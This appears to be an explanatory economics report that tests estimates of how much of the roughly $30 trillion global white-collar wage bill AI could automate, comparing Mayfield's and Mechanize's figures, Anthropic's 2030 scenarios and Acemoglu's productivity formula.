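# Could AI Automate a Large Share of the $30 Trillion Global White-Collar Wage Bill?

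## What the $30 trillion figure counts

The white-collar wage bill is what employers worldwide pay in a year to people who work mainly with information, usually at a desk. A widely used estimate is $30 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Investors and AI companies use that sum to describe the market for software that can do office work. Forecasters disagree about how much of that work AI could take over. Some expect AI to do most of it within years. Others think only a small share will be worth automating this decade, and still others expect AI to take over many tasks while wages move to other work.

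White-collar workers are managers, professionals such as accountants and software developers, technicians, clerks and some sales staff. Each occupation consists of tasks, such as reconciling an account or drafting a contract. Automation means AI completes a task that an employer used to pay a person to do. Augmentation means a person still does the task but uses AI to do it faster or better. Researchers score tasks and occupations for "exposure", the extent to which AI could do them or speed them up. These scores don't measure adoption (actual use) or job loss.

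### Mayfield's arithmetic

The $30 trillion figure comes from *The $6 Trillion AI Teammate Economy is Here* (2025), a short blog post by the venture capital firm Mayfield. Mayfield counts 90 to 100 million white-collar jobs in the United States, or 60 percent of all US jobs, and estimates spending at $105,000 to $135,000 per employee. It extrapolates from these figures to $30 trillion worldwide. It then assumes that "AI teammates" will capture 20 percent of roles by 2030, which gives the $6 trillion in the title. For comparison, it puts global spending on enterprise software at $660 billion.

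The US part of this estimate is fairly plausible. Multiplying the number of jobs by the spending per job gives $9.5 trillion to $13.5 trillion. Total compensation of US employees, including benefits and employer contributions, was $15.05 trillion in 2024, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Income* (2026), the St. Louis Federal Reserve's copy of the official accounts. Mayfield's white-collar workers would therefore hold 60 percent of the jobs and receive 63 to 90 percent of total compensation. The lower half of that range is believable, since office workers earn more than average. The top is not believable because it would leave the other 67 million or so workers with about $23,000 each, including benefits.

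The problem lies in the step from the United States to the world, which Mayfield does not show. At $105,000 to $135,000 each, $30 trillion pays for only 222 to 286 million people. Excluding Americans leaves between 120 and 195 million for all other countries combined. Japan alone had 28.7 million managers, professionals, technicians and clerks in 2024, or 42 percent of its employed people, not counting sales staff, according to *Employment by occupation and sex* (2026) from JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute.

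*World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025), a report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, puts managers, professionals and technicians at 20.1 percent of the world's workers. It projects that employment will grow by 53 million people, or 1.5 percent, in 2025, which implies a base of about 3.5 billion workers, roughly 710 million of them in these three groups. The total should also include clerks, but the ILO groups them with shop workers, craftspeople and machine operators in a medium-skill class that covers 39.7 percent of employment. In Japan clerks are 21 percent of the employed, but poorer countries have far fewer offices. If clerks are 5 percent of workers worldwide, which is an assumption, they add about 175 million people and bring the total to about 890 million.

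The count of 890 million workers is three to four times the number implied by Mayfield's figures. Divided among that many people, $30 trillion comes to about $34,000 each, a third or less of the spending per worker that Mayfield starts from. In effect, the post overstates the total by pricing the world's office workers at American rates and understates it by leaving most of them out.

The ILO's classes do not exactly match the everyday idea of office work. Its professionals include doctors, nurses and university teachers, who do much of their work away from a desk, while sales staff whom many people would call white-collar are in another class. The 890 million figure is therefore rough and probably too high.

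### Rebuilding the total from national accounts

A sounder way to estimate the total is to start from world output and narrow it down. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the ILO puts it at 52.4 percent for the world in 2024. According to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), the ILO counts wages and salaries, benefits in kind, employers' social contributions, and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work. The last item matters a good deal because almost half of the global workforce is self-employed.

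World GDP was $111.7 trillion in 2024, according to World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). Labour's 52.4 percent share of that is $58.5 trillion, or about $16,600 per worker. For white-collar pay to total $30 trillion, white-collar workers, who are a quarter of the world's workers, would have to receive about half of all labour income.

White-collar wages could total $30 trillion because so many white-collar workers live in rich countries. High-income countries produced $71.3 trillion of 2024 world GDP, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for High Income Countries* (2026), and the ILO finds that managers, professionals and technicians make up 44.3 percent of their workers. If those countries have about a sixth of the world's workforce, the ILO's averages imply that these groups make up only about 15 percent of workers elsewhere. The table calculates the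 wage bill separately for each set of countries, applying the global labour share to both and assuming that clerks are 10 percent of workers in rich countries and 4 percent elsewhere.

| | High-income countries | All other countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2024 | $71.3 trillion | $40.3 trillion | $111.7 trillion |
| Labour income, at 52.4 percent of GDP | $37.4 trillion | $21.1 trillion | $58.5 trillion |
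| White-collar share of labour income (assumed) | 55–70 percent | 25–40 percent | 44–59 percent |
| White-collar labour income | $20.6–26.2 trillion | $5.3–8.5 trillion | $26–35 trillion |
| White-collar workers, roughly | 320 million | 570 million | 890 million |
| Labour income per white-collar worker | $64,000–82,000 | $9,000–15,000 | $29,000–39,000 |

The third row is the least certain. In rich countries, white-collar workers are about 54 percent of workers on these assumptions and earn more than average, so a share of pay below 55 percent is hard to defend. The upper figure of 70 percent is in the lower, more believable half of the range that Mayfield's numbers imply for the United States. Less is known about other countries, where the range is 25 to 40 percent of labour income. The top of that range is 1.6 times the bottom, compared with about 1.3 times for rich countries. White-collar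 workers in these other countries would earn about 1.3 times the average if their share were 25 percent, and about twice the average if it were 40 percent.

The result is $26 trillion to $35 trillion, with $30 trillion near the middle, so Mayfield's total is defensible even though its derivation is not. Between 71 and 83 percent of the money is in high-income countries, depending on which ends of the two ranges one combines, although nearly two thirds of the workers are elsewhere. This split affects how much of the total AI could reach, because a system that cost $20,000 a year to run in place of one worker would save employers money in most rich countries but lose them money in most others.

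Two adjustments would raise the range slightly. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world GDP at $118.2 trillion in 2025, about 6 percent more than in 2024. If the shares stayed the same, the range for 2025 would be $27 trillion to $37 trillion. The global labour share may also be slightly too low for rich countries. The IMF's figures imply US GDP of about $30.7 trillion in 2025, and US employees received 51 percent of it, not counting the earnings of the self-employed.

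All of these sums use market exchange rates. Economists often convert at purchasing power parity instead, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in poor countries. On that basis, the IMF's world GDP for 2025 is $210.3 trillion, and labour income at the same share of GDP would be $110 trillion. The split between countries also changes. The IMF's 43 advanced economies, a group close to the World Bank's high-income countries, account for 39.4 percent of world output at purchasing power parity and 13.9 percent of the population. Purchasing power parity is better for comparing living standards, but market rates are right for a wage bill that AI companies hope to turn into sales, because an employer in Lagos or Hanoi pays for imported software at the market exchange rate.

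### Mechanize's $60 trillion

The startup Mechanize, which three researchers from the AI research group Epoch AI launched in April 2025, uses a larger total. Its stated aim is the "full automation of the economy", and it calls the potential market "absurdly large". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) gives the figures from the company's website, which are around $18 trillion a year for all US workers' pay and around $60 trillion worldwide. These sums cover all work, including farming, building and nursing, though co-founder Tamay Besiroglu said the company's immediate focus was white-collar work.

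The world figure is close to the $58.5 trillion above. The US figure, $18 trillion, looks high. It is a fifth more than the $15.05 trillion that employers paid in 2024, including benefits and contributions, and 45 percent more than wages and salaries alone. TrendForce's *United States* (2026), which republishes the official series, shows employee compensation rising to $15.77 trillion in 2025 and to an annual rate of $16.49 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, still below $18 trillion. Mechanize wrote of "workers" and may have meant to include the self-employed, as the ILO does. Their labour income would have to be nearly $3 trillion to close the 2024 gap.

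### Wages, compensation and spending per employee

Such totals differ partly because they include different things. US wages and salaries were $12.97 trillion in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross domestic income* (2026). Total compensation also includes what the accounts call supplements, chiefly employers' pension and health insurance contributions and payroll taxes. These came to $2.77 trillion, according to FRED's *Compensation of employees* (2026), or about 21 cents for every dollar of wages and salaries.

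Mayfield's term "spend per employee" could mean compensation alone, or it could also include recruitment, office space, equipment and software licences. Mayfield's job counts imply that the United States has 150 to 167 million jobs, which makes average compensation $90,000 to $100,000 per job. A range of $105,000 to $135,000 for the better-paid part of the workforce therefore probably refers to total compensation.

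What counts as wages changes the global figure by trillions of dollars. The range of $26 trillion to $35 trillion includes employers' contributions and the earnings of self-employed professionals. If employers' contributions made up the same share of labour costs worldwide as in the United States, pay alone would be $21 trillion to $29 trillion, and $30 trillion would be slightly too high. Leaving out the self-employed, who have no employer to pay them, would lower the range further.

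Defining white-collar work more narrowly changes the total even more. Allwork.Space's *BofA analysts project agentic AI spending could hit $155 billion by 2030* (2025) reports a Bank of America estimate that knowledge workers earn $18.6 trillion a year. The estimate covers sales, marketing, customer support, finance, human resources, IT and operations. It leaves out teachers, doctors and most lawyers, whom the ILO counts as professionals.

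### Four meanings of "reach"

Even when people agree on the size of the wage bill, a claim that AI could "reach" part of it can refer to any of four amounts: the wages employers pay for tasks AI can do, the wages for tasks employers have actually handed to AI, the wages workers lose as a result, or the revenue AI companies earn. The consultancy McKinsey estimated the first of these in 2017, for the automation technology of the time.

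A hypothetical accounting firm has 20 employees who cost $100,000 each, including benefits and employer taxes, so its wage bill is $2 million. AI can code transactions, reconcile bank statements, answer routine emails and prepare tax returns, which together fill 60 percent of the employees' paid hours. The wages for those tasks are $1.2 million, $800,000 less than the full wage bill.

The partners give the AI only the transaction coding and the reconciliations. They leave tax returns with the staff because a partner signs each one and would have to check it line by line anyway, and they have not yet moved the emails over. The two tasks given to the AI took up 25 percent of paid hours, or $500,000 in wages. During the year two clerks leave and the firm does not replace them, so its wages fall by $200,000. Staff spend the other $300,000 worth of hours checking the AI's work and advising clients.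 The AI company charges the firm $40,000.

| Meaning of "reach" | At the invented firm | Share of its wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for tasks AI can do | $1,200,000 | 60 percent |
| Wages for tasks handed to AI | $500,000 | 25 percent |
| Wages lost by workers | $200,000 | 10 percent |
| Revenue earned by the AI company | $40,000 | 2 percent |

Scaling these percentages up to $30 trillion would put AI's reach at $18 trillion, $7.5 trillion, $3 trillion or $600 billion, even though all of the percentages describe the same firm.

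The four sums can also change independently. If the firm wins new clients with its cheaper bookkeeping and hires replacements for the two clerks, wages lost drop to zero and the other three sums do not change. Workers can also lose wages without losing jobs, if nobody leaves but the partners freeze salaries because the work has become easier. If the two clerks find similar jobs elsewhere, the firm's wage bill shrinks but the country's does not. The AI company can even earn money without automating any task. A chatbot augments the work of an accountant who uses it to write better memos, and the subscription still counts as revenue.

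After paying for the AI, the firm has $160,000 of the clerks' wages left, which goes to the partners as profit or to clients as lower fees. An employer has little reason to automate a task if the AI costs as much as the labour it saves, unless the AI does the work better or faster than staff did. AI suppliers' revenue from automation should therefore normally be smaller than the wages it replaces, and competition between suppliers can make it much smaller.

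Mayfield blurs these distinctions with its $6 trillion figure. The figure is a fifth of the wage bill, representing wages for work that would be handed to AI, but Mayfield presents it as a market and compares it with software sales, which are revenue. Mayfield expects AI to increase employment, so the figure is not a forecast of lost wages. The Bank of America analysts estimated wages and revenue separately. Allwork.Space reports that they expected AI agents to handle 10 percent of the workflows in their seven fields by 2030, worth $1.9 trillion in wages, and spending on such agents to reach $155 billion. That is about eight cents of revenue for each dollar of wages for the work handed over.

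## The view that AI could do most white-collar work within years

Bank of America's analysts expect AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, to handle a tenth of the workflows in seven office fields by 2030. Some of the people building these systems expect far more. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which reported his warning, lists technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk. Amodei described one possible future in which AI cures cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and 20 percent of people don't have jobs.

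Critics reply that AI executives make such warnings to advertise their products. Amodei thinks sceptics should ask, "Well, what if they're right?" He has also suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses their models, which would cost Anthropic money.

Eliminating half of entry-level white-collar jobs would cut the white-collar wage bill by much less than half, because junior staff are a minority and earn less than average. In a hypothetical example where they hold a fifth of white-collar jobs and earn 60 percent of average pay, eliminating half of their jobs would cut the wage bill by 6 percent.

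Amodei's later statements go well beyond junior staff. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace lower-skilled workers first and then higher-skilled ones (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). In May he sounded more hopeful, suggesting that if AI took over nine-tenths of a job, people would expand the remaining tenth. By June he was arguing that enduring job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI broadly replicates human cognition (Business Today, 2026). On this reasoning, people who lose office jobs can't count on moving to other office jobs, since AI could learn those too.

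Fortune (2025) reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect a "drop in white-collar workers" within two to five years even if AI progress stalls. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, groups Amodei with the economist Anton Korinek among "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly a decade.

### An AI hired like a remote employee

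People who hold this view often picture a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could take on much as it would a person who works from home. The employer would give it an email account and access to the company's software, explain the job and assign work. The AI would ask colleagues for missing information, notice when priorities changed and hand in finished work. The firm would not have to redesign its procedures first, which new software often requires.

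Mechanize, the startup with the $60 trillion market estimate, wants to supply the training material for such a worker. In its launch announcement, it promised simulated workplaces that capture "the full scope of what people do at their jobs", including coordination with others, interruptions, and long tasks that lack clear criteria for success. The company bets that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary labour, but concedes that current models are too unreliable to deliver most of that value.

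Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) reports that the company started with software engineering and is building virtual environments that mimic an office desktop. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Software suits this method because a computer can grade huge numbers of attempts by checking whether each program passes its tests. Nobody can grade a hiring decision or strategic advice that quickly. To expand from programming to other office work, the company therefore needs good ways to score work whose results are slow to appear or open to dispute.

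### From computer work to replaced workers

Most office work already passes through a computer, as documents, messages, spreadsheets and video calls, but this isn't true of the work in every profession. A nurse charts vital signs on a screen, but AI can't bathe a patient, as Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* points out.

The next claim is that AI companies can train systems to do this work. They have done so for many separate tasks, such as reviewing contracts and summarising documents, and agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The claim that they can train a system to do whole jobs reliably is still a prediction. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in which Claude handles every task listed in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.

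The biggest difference between AI and a human workforce is that AI can be copied. An employer that wants a hundred more accountants must find a hundred people who each spent years learning the job, whereas an AI company trains one model and runs a hundred copies. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* explains that training a leading model is expensive but running additional copies is cheap. Software already works this way, but copying without limit is a prediction, because every running copy needs chips and electricity.

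AI must also cost less than the employee it replaces. It already costs less than a person for many single tasks, but an employer who wants to replace a whole job has to pay for checking and mistakes as well. Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year and a manager costs $160,000, both including benefits and employer taxes, and an agent can do the employee's work for $10,000. If the manager spends half of each week checking the agent's output, the total cost is $90,000, which saves only $10,000. If the agent becomes reliable enough to need only an hour of checking a week, the employer saves most of the $100,000.

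Finally, proponents expect competition to make adoption hard to refuse. A firm that automates can undercut its rivals, which must follow or lose customers. According to Axios, Amodei and others expect business leaders to see the savings "almost overnight", stop creating and refilling posts, and then replace staff with AI agents. This is mostly a prediction. Axios pointed to job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, but quoted only CrowdStrike citing AI as a reason. Some pressure on hiring was already visible in 2025, though, when Axios itself required managers to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before it would approve the post.

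### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios for what AI could do to the US economy. Jassem (2026) covered them in The National on 22 September under the headline *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs in four years*, which matches only the most extreme scenario. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the technical paper behind the scenarios, attach no probabilities to any of the three and say they are not predictions.

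The economists divide US workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62.4 percent of workers, and in the model AI directly affects only these. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI cannot do the work of electricians or cooks. All three scenarios start in mid-2026, when AI could affect an estimated 14 percent of US work and people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of the total. The scenarios then diverge according to these assumptions:

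| Assumption for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all US work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in the cost of work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that automates rather than augments | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI automates | 50 | 25 | 0 |
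| Ease of finding a job in the other group, relative to normal | 100% | 47% | 24% |
| Share of the other group's worker shortfall that employers try to fill each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The model weights tasks by the wages employers paid for them in 2024, before AI had much effect. Multiplying the assumptions therefore gives the shares of cognitive pay that go to tasks AI can affect, tasks done with AI, and tasks AI automates. These shares appear at the top of the next table, above the economists' own results.

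| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, share of cognitive pay | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Tasks done with AI, share of cognitive pay | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Tasks AI automates, share of cognitive pay | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| Cognitive wage bill, compared with no AI | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
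| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

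In every scenario, the cognitive wage bill falls by less than the share of work that AI automates. Cheaper automated work makes the economy larger, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. In the modest and substantial scenarios, new tasks also replace some of the automated ones.

These percentages can be converted to dollars. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) charts US GDP without AI at $33.56 trillion in 2030. In the model, workers receive 60 percent of that, including benefits, and cognitive workers receive 62.4 percent of that share, or about $12.6 trillion. Cognitive workers would lose about $40 billion a year in the modest scenario, $580 billion in the substantial one and $3.9 trillion in the extreme one. The last two figures are probably too low, because the model starts everyone on the same wage, while real office workers earn more than average.

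In the extreme scenario, other workers gain slightly more than cognitive workers lose, so total labour income is 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI. Owners of capital receive almost all of the extra output, and their income is 81 percent higher.

The projected job losses depend heavily on how quickly employers can cut pay. Korinek and colleagues assume that half the gap between actual cognitive wages and the level that would clear the market closes each year. When they rerun the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, cognitive employment falls by only 1.3 percent, but wages end up 42 percent below their path without AI. With very rigid wages, employment falls by 28.5 percent and wages end up 2.8 percent above that path. Multiplying employment by pay gives a fall in the wage bill of about 43 percent in the flexible case and 27 percent in the rigid one, so total white-collar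 pay falls more in the case where fewer jobs are lost.

The results also depend on the supply of chips and data centres. The economists assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what its owners can charge for it. If it grew by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent rather than 32 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower rather than 10 percent higher.

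The extreme scenario requires the share of US work done with AI to rise from 1.4 percent to 30 percent in three and a half years, about a twentyfold increase. Anthropic thinks this would probably take self-improving AI systems and fast adoption. Among the economists who reviewed a draft, some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, some felt that the modest one understated effects already visible in the data, and others doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

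Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 US adults, and the typical answers implied something close to the substantial scenario, with cognitive employment down 4.2 percent by 2030. About a tenth held views in line with the extreme scenario.

### Years or decades

Only the most extreme of the three scenarios from Amodei's own company reaches the unemployment he forecast in 2025. Overall unemployment rises to 11.9 percent in that scenario, near the bottom of his 10 to 20 percent range, and stays below 5 percent in the other two. McCrory, who co-wrote the scenarios, is also more cautious than Amodei about the near term. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", Lichtenberg quotes him as writing in July 2026, "at least not because of AI". McCrory does not rule out a much larger effect later, if AI begins to automate innovation itself.

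The founders of Mechanize want full automation "as fast as possible" but expected it to take a long time. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel asked two of them in 2025 when they expected a drop-in remote worker. Ege Erdil said around 2045 for a system that could do "literally everything" a remote worker does, and Tamay Besiroglu said about five years sooner.

They reasoned from the pace at which AI had gained major abilities, such as playing complex games, using language and reasoning. By Besiroglu's count, one arrived about every three years, or with every thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. He thought AI companies could manage only three or four more tenfold increases before spending a sizeable share of world output on chips, data centres and energy. At the old rate, those increases would yield roughly one more major ability, and he named several that might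 still be missing, including staying coherent over long periods and acting independently.

Erdil added that people underestimate how varied jobs are. Travel agents spend most of their time on things other than booking flights, so an AI that books flights doesn't replace them. He also doubted that knowledge turns easily into competent action. Claude could give decent advice on the video game Pokémon Red, but it got stuck in one cave for 48 hours when it played the game.

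Patel argued for shorter timelines using an idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner's idea is that models already have much of the intelligence they need, but developers hold them back by giving them too little context and no practice with ordinary office software. Removing such limits can take little extra computing power. Patel estimated that turning a text-prediction model into a useful chatbot took about 1 percent more, and suggested that getting models to work independently on a computer for long stretches might take a similarly small amount. Besiroglu replied that such steps look easy only in hindsight, because each one rests on years of work on data, hardware and training methods. The rapid progress of agents since then supports Patel's view, though long programming tasks are still a narrower test than a whole remote job.

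The two sides also give dates for different events. Erdil's 2045 date is for an AI that can do everything a remote worker does, while Amodei's forecast requires only an AI that can replace half of junior staff. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI can affect only 80 percent of cognitive work, yet the cognitive wage bill falls by almost a third. AI could therefore take a large part of white-collar pay well before anyone builds the AI Erdil describes.

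## The view that only a small share will be worth automating this decade

An AI that can do an office task may still not be worth using, because a firm has to set it up, connect it to its records and correct its mistakes. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu therefore counts only the tasks that firms could profitably give to AI. The paper, first circulated in 2024, estimates that these tasks make up less than 5 percent of the US economy's work by value over ten years.

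### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The theorem implies that if a task makes up 10 percent of all costs in the economy and becomes 20 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 10 percent of 20 percent, or 2 percent.

Acemoglu's estimate uses four inputs, which appear in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator for rerunning his formula. Tasks exposed to AI account for 20 percent of GDP. Firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks. On these tasks, AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on average, and labour makes up 53.5 percent of the total cost. Multiplying the four inputs gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. He lowers this to 0.53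 percent to allow for harder tasks, where he expects smaller savings.

The 27 percent comes from early experiments with call-centre workers and people doing writing tasks. In those experiments AI helped people work faster rather than replacing them, so the 4.6 percent covers augmentation as well as automation.

US compensation, including benefits, totaled $15.05 trillion in 2024. On Acemoglu's figures, about $690 billion of that paid for tasks that AI would take over or speed up. Employers would save about $190 billion, though neither sum is a forecast of lost wages.

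### Where the 23 percent comes from

Acemoglu took the 23 percent from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) searched the O*NET database and found 420 tasks that such software might do, such as inspecting products for defects. They surveyed people who knew the tasks to learn how accurate a worker has to be. Then they estimated the five-year cost of an equally accurate system and compared it with the pay and benefits each firm would save.

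Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their effort checking ingredients. A camera system that spotted spoiled food would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. They estimate that such a system would cost $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain. At their 5 percent discount rate, a firm would need to spend about $630,000 a year on labor for one visual task to recover those costs, even if data and computing were free. That is about the full-time pay of six people who cost $100,000 each, so most firms are too small for the system to save them money.

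Vision tasks received 1.6 percent of pay in US businesses outside farming, and firms could profitably automate about 0.4 percent of pay, or 23 percent of the vision total. Cheaper data, cheaper engineering or lower accuracy requirements, changed one at a time, raised the 23 percent to 33 percent at most. The ratio rose much more when the researchers changed how firms obtained the system:

- With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, it was 49 percent.
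- With a single system doing each task for the whole US economy, it was 88 percent.

Svanberg and colleagues doubted that many firms would soon share systems. Software that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, and suppliers would have to persuade thousands of separate firms. They expected automation to be gradual. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary by members of the team, describes a first wave in tasks already worth automating, then a slower phase that depends on lower costs or new ways of selling the technology.

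The 23 percent is also based on costs at the time of the study, so applying it to the next ten years, as Acemoglu does, amounts to assuming that costs barely fall. In simulations by Svanberg and colleagues, half of the pay for vision tasks would be worth automating by 2026 if system costs halved every year. If costs fell by 10 percent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

### Whether the ratio applies to language models

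A general language model avoids most of the cost that ruled out the bakery's camera, because an AI company has already built the model and thousands of firms share it. One manufacturer that the researchers studied wanted software to recognise its spare parts in customers' photographs, which would have required training on the manufacturer's own images. With text, a firm can often skip the training by supplying a product manual or price list along with the question.

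Svanberg and colleagues acknowledged that language skills carry over between settings better than vision does, and that text data is often cheaper to collect. But they expected many firms to need custom training for specialised knowledge, and left open how many language tasks could do without it.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) puts the profitable share for language models at "roughly 100%". In the experiment behind that figure, 300 translators completed nearly 1,400 tasks with AI help, and the models cost less than a dollar in total to run. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), an experiment that compares newer models' costs with what people earn on online research platforms, the two most accurate models got 82.5% of answers right for less than 25 cents a task.

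Besides the running costs, an employer has to pay staff to check the AI's work. Suppose an office receives 10,000 routine emails a year and pays staff $18,000 to answer them. At 25 cents each, AI could draft the replies for $2,500. If checking a draft takes staff half as long as writing a reply did, checking costs $9,000 and the office saves $6,500. If they have to check every fact and rewrite a quarter of the replies, the saving could disappear. This office's decision depends on how often the AI is wrong, and hardly at all on the cost of building the system.

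AI's error rate is falling but is still high enough to matter. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) asked experienced workers whether a manager would accept AI output without edits. Leading models met that standard on about 60 percent of 90-minute text tasks in mid-2024 and just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the pass rate would be a little above 80 percent by late 2026, and nearly one in five answers would still need edits.

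*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer vision study by several of the same researchers, found that a firm acting alone could profitably automate about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks, even less than the earlier 23 percent. The study let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person, and most of the 11 percent came from this partial automation. Making a good model nearly perfect costs far more than building a good one, so firms often save the most by settling for a good model. The profitable share rises sharply when several firms use the same system.

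For language models, 49 to 88 percent is a more suitable range than 23 percent. The 49 percent figure applies when a firm needs some engineering but no custom training, and the 88 percent figure applies when a shared product can handle the task for everyone. Both figures still come from vision tasks, and nobody has measured the equivalent share for office work as a whole.

### Rerunning the formula

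The table below shows how the result changes with the inputs. The two late-2026 rows combine Svanberg and colleagues' 49 and 88 percent with the exposure and cost assumptions from Anthropic's substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030. The last row uses the inputs from a 2024 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which applies the same formula. These include a labour share of 57 percent, instead of the 53.5 percent used in every other row.

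| Inputs | Exposed share of economy | Profitable share of exposed tasks | Share of all work | Share of US white-collar pay, at most | Labour cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 4.6% | 7% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Newer vision ratio | 20% | 11% | 2.2% | 4% | 27% | 0.3% |
| Small engineering team | 20% | 49% | 9.8% | 16% | 27% | 1.4% |
| One shared system | 20% | 88% | 17.6% | 28% | 27% | 2.5% |
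| First two inputs doubled | 40% | 46% | 18.4% | 29% | 27% | 2.7% |
| Late 2026, cautious | 30% | 49% | 14.7% | 24% | 36% | 2.8% |
| Late 2026, high | 50% | 88% | 44.0% | 71% | 55% | 12.9% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 30.0% | 48% | 40% | 6.8% |

Each figure in the white-collar column is the share of all work divided by 62.4 percent, the cognitive occupations' share of US jobs. This calculation assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations. It probably overstates the affected share of white-collar work somewhat, because cognitive workers earn more than average and some exposed tasks belong to other occupations.

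The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The inputs that could reasonably change the most therefore matter the most. The cost saving could perhaps double, and exposure could be two and a half or three times as high. The profitable share could be nearly four times Acemoglu's figure, which came from a different technology. This makes it the weakest of his inputs and the one with the most influence on how much pay AI could reach. Exposure explains more of the gap between his estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, because they use three times his exposure figure and about twice his profitable share.

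If the percentages in the white-collar column held worldwide, Acemoglu's 7 percent would mean that employers could profitably give to AI, or do with its help, tasks that account for about $2 trillion of the $30 trillion white-collar wage bill. The cautious late-2026 figure of 24 percent would raise that to about $7 trillion, and the high figure of 71 percent to about $21 trillion. These sums are too high because lower wages in poorer countries make fewer tasks worth automating there.

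The high row is close to an upper limit because it assumes that AI affects half of all work and that shared products fit nearly every firm and need little checking. The cautious row is easier to defend. Anthropic estimates that AI could already affect 14 percent of US work in mid-2026, so the share could reach 30 percent within a decade even if progress were much slower than it has been recently. Even the cautious row has three times as much work worth automating as Acemoglu estimates.

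*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* also reran the formula, dropping the 23 percent and raising the average productivity effect to 61.2 percent to allow for larger models. With exposure of 19.9 percent and a labour share of 57 percent, the gain is about 7 percent over ten years. A 2025 follow-up with the same title, covering consulting, data analysis and management tasks, raised the productivity effect to 175.1 percent, which makes the gain almost 20 percent. That result is too high because the formula uses a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A 175.1 percent rise in output per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64 percent, so the gain is again about 7 percent.

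Companies also take time to automate tasks, even when doing so is profitable. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a wider range of work as exposed to AI, but bases its adoption timeline on how the commercial web and cloud computing spread. Anthropic's economists also assume slow adoption in their modest scenario, where AI is used for 4 percent of tasks across the economy by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). That share is close to Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, but AI reaches it several years sooner.

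### AI as a normal technology

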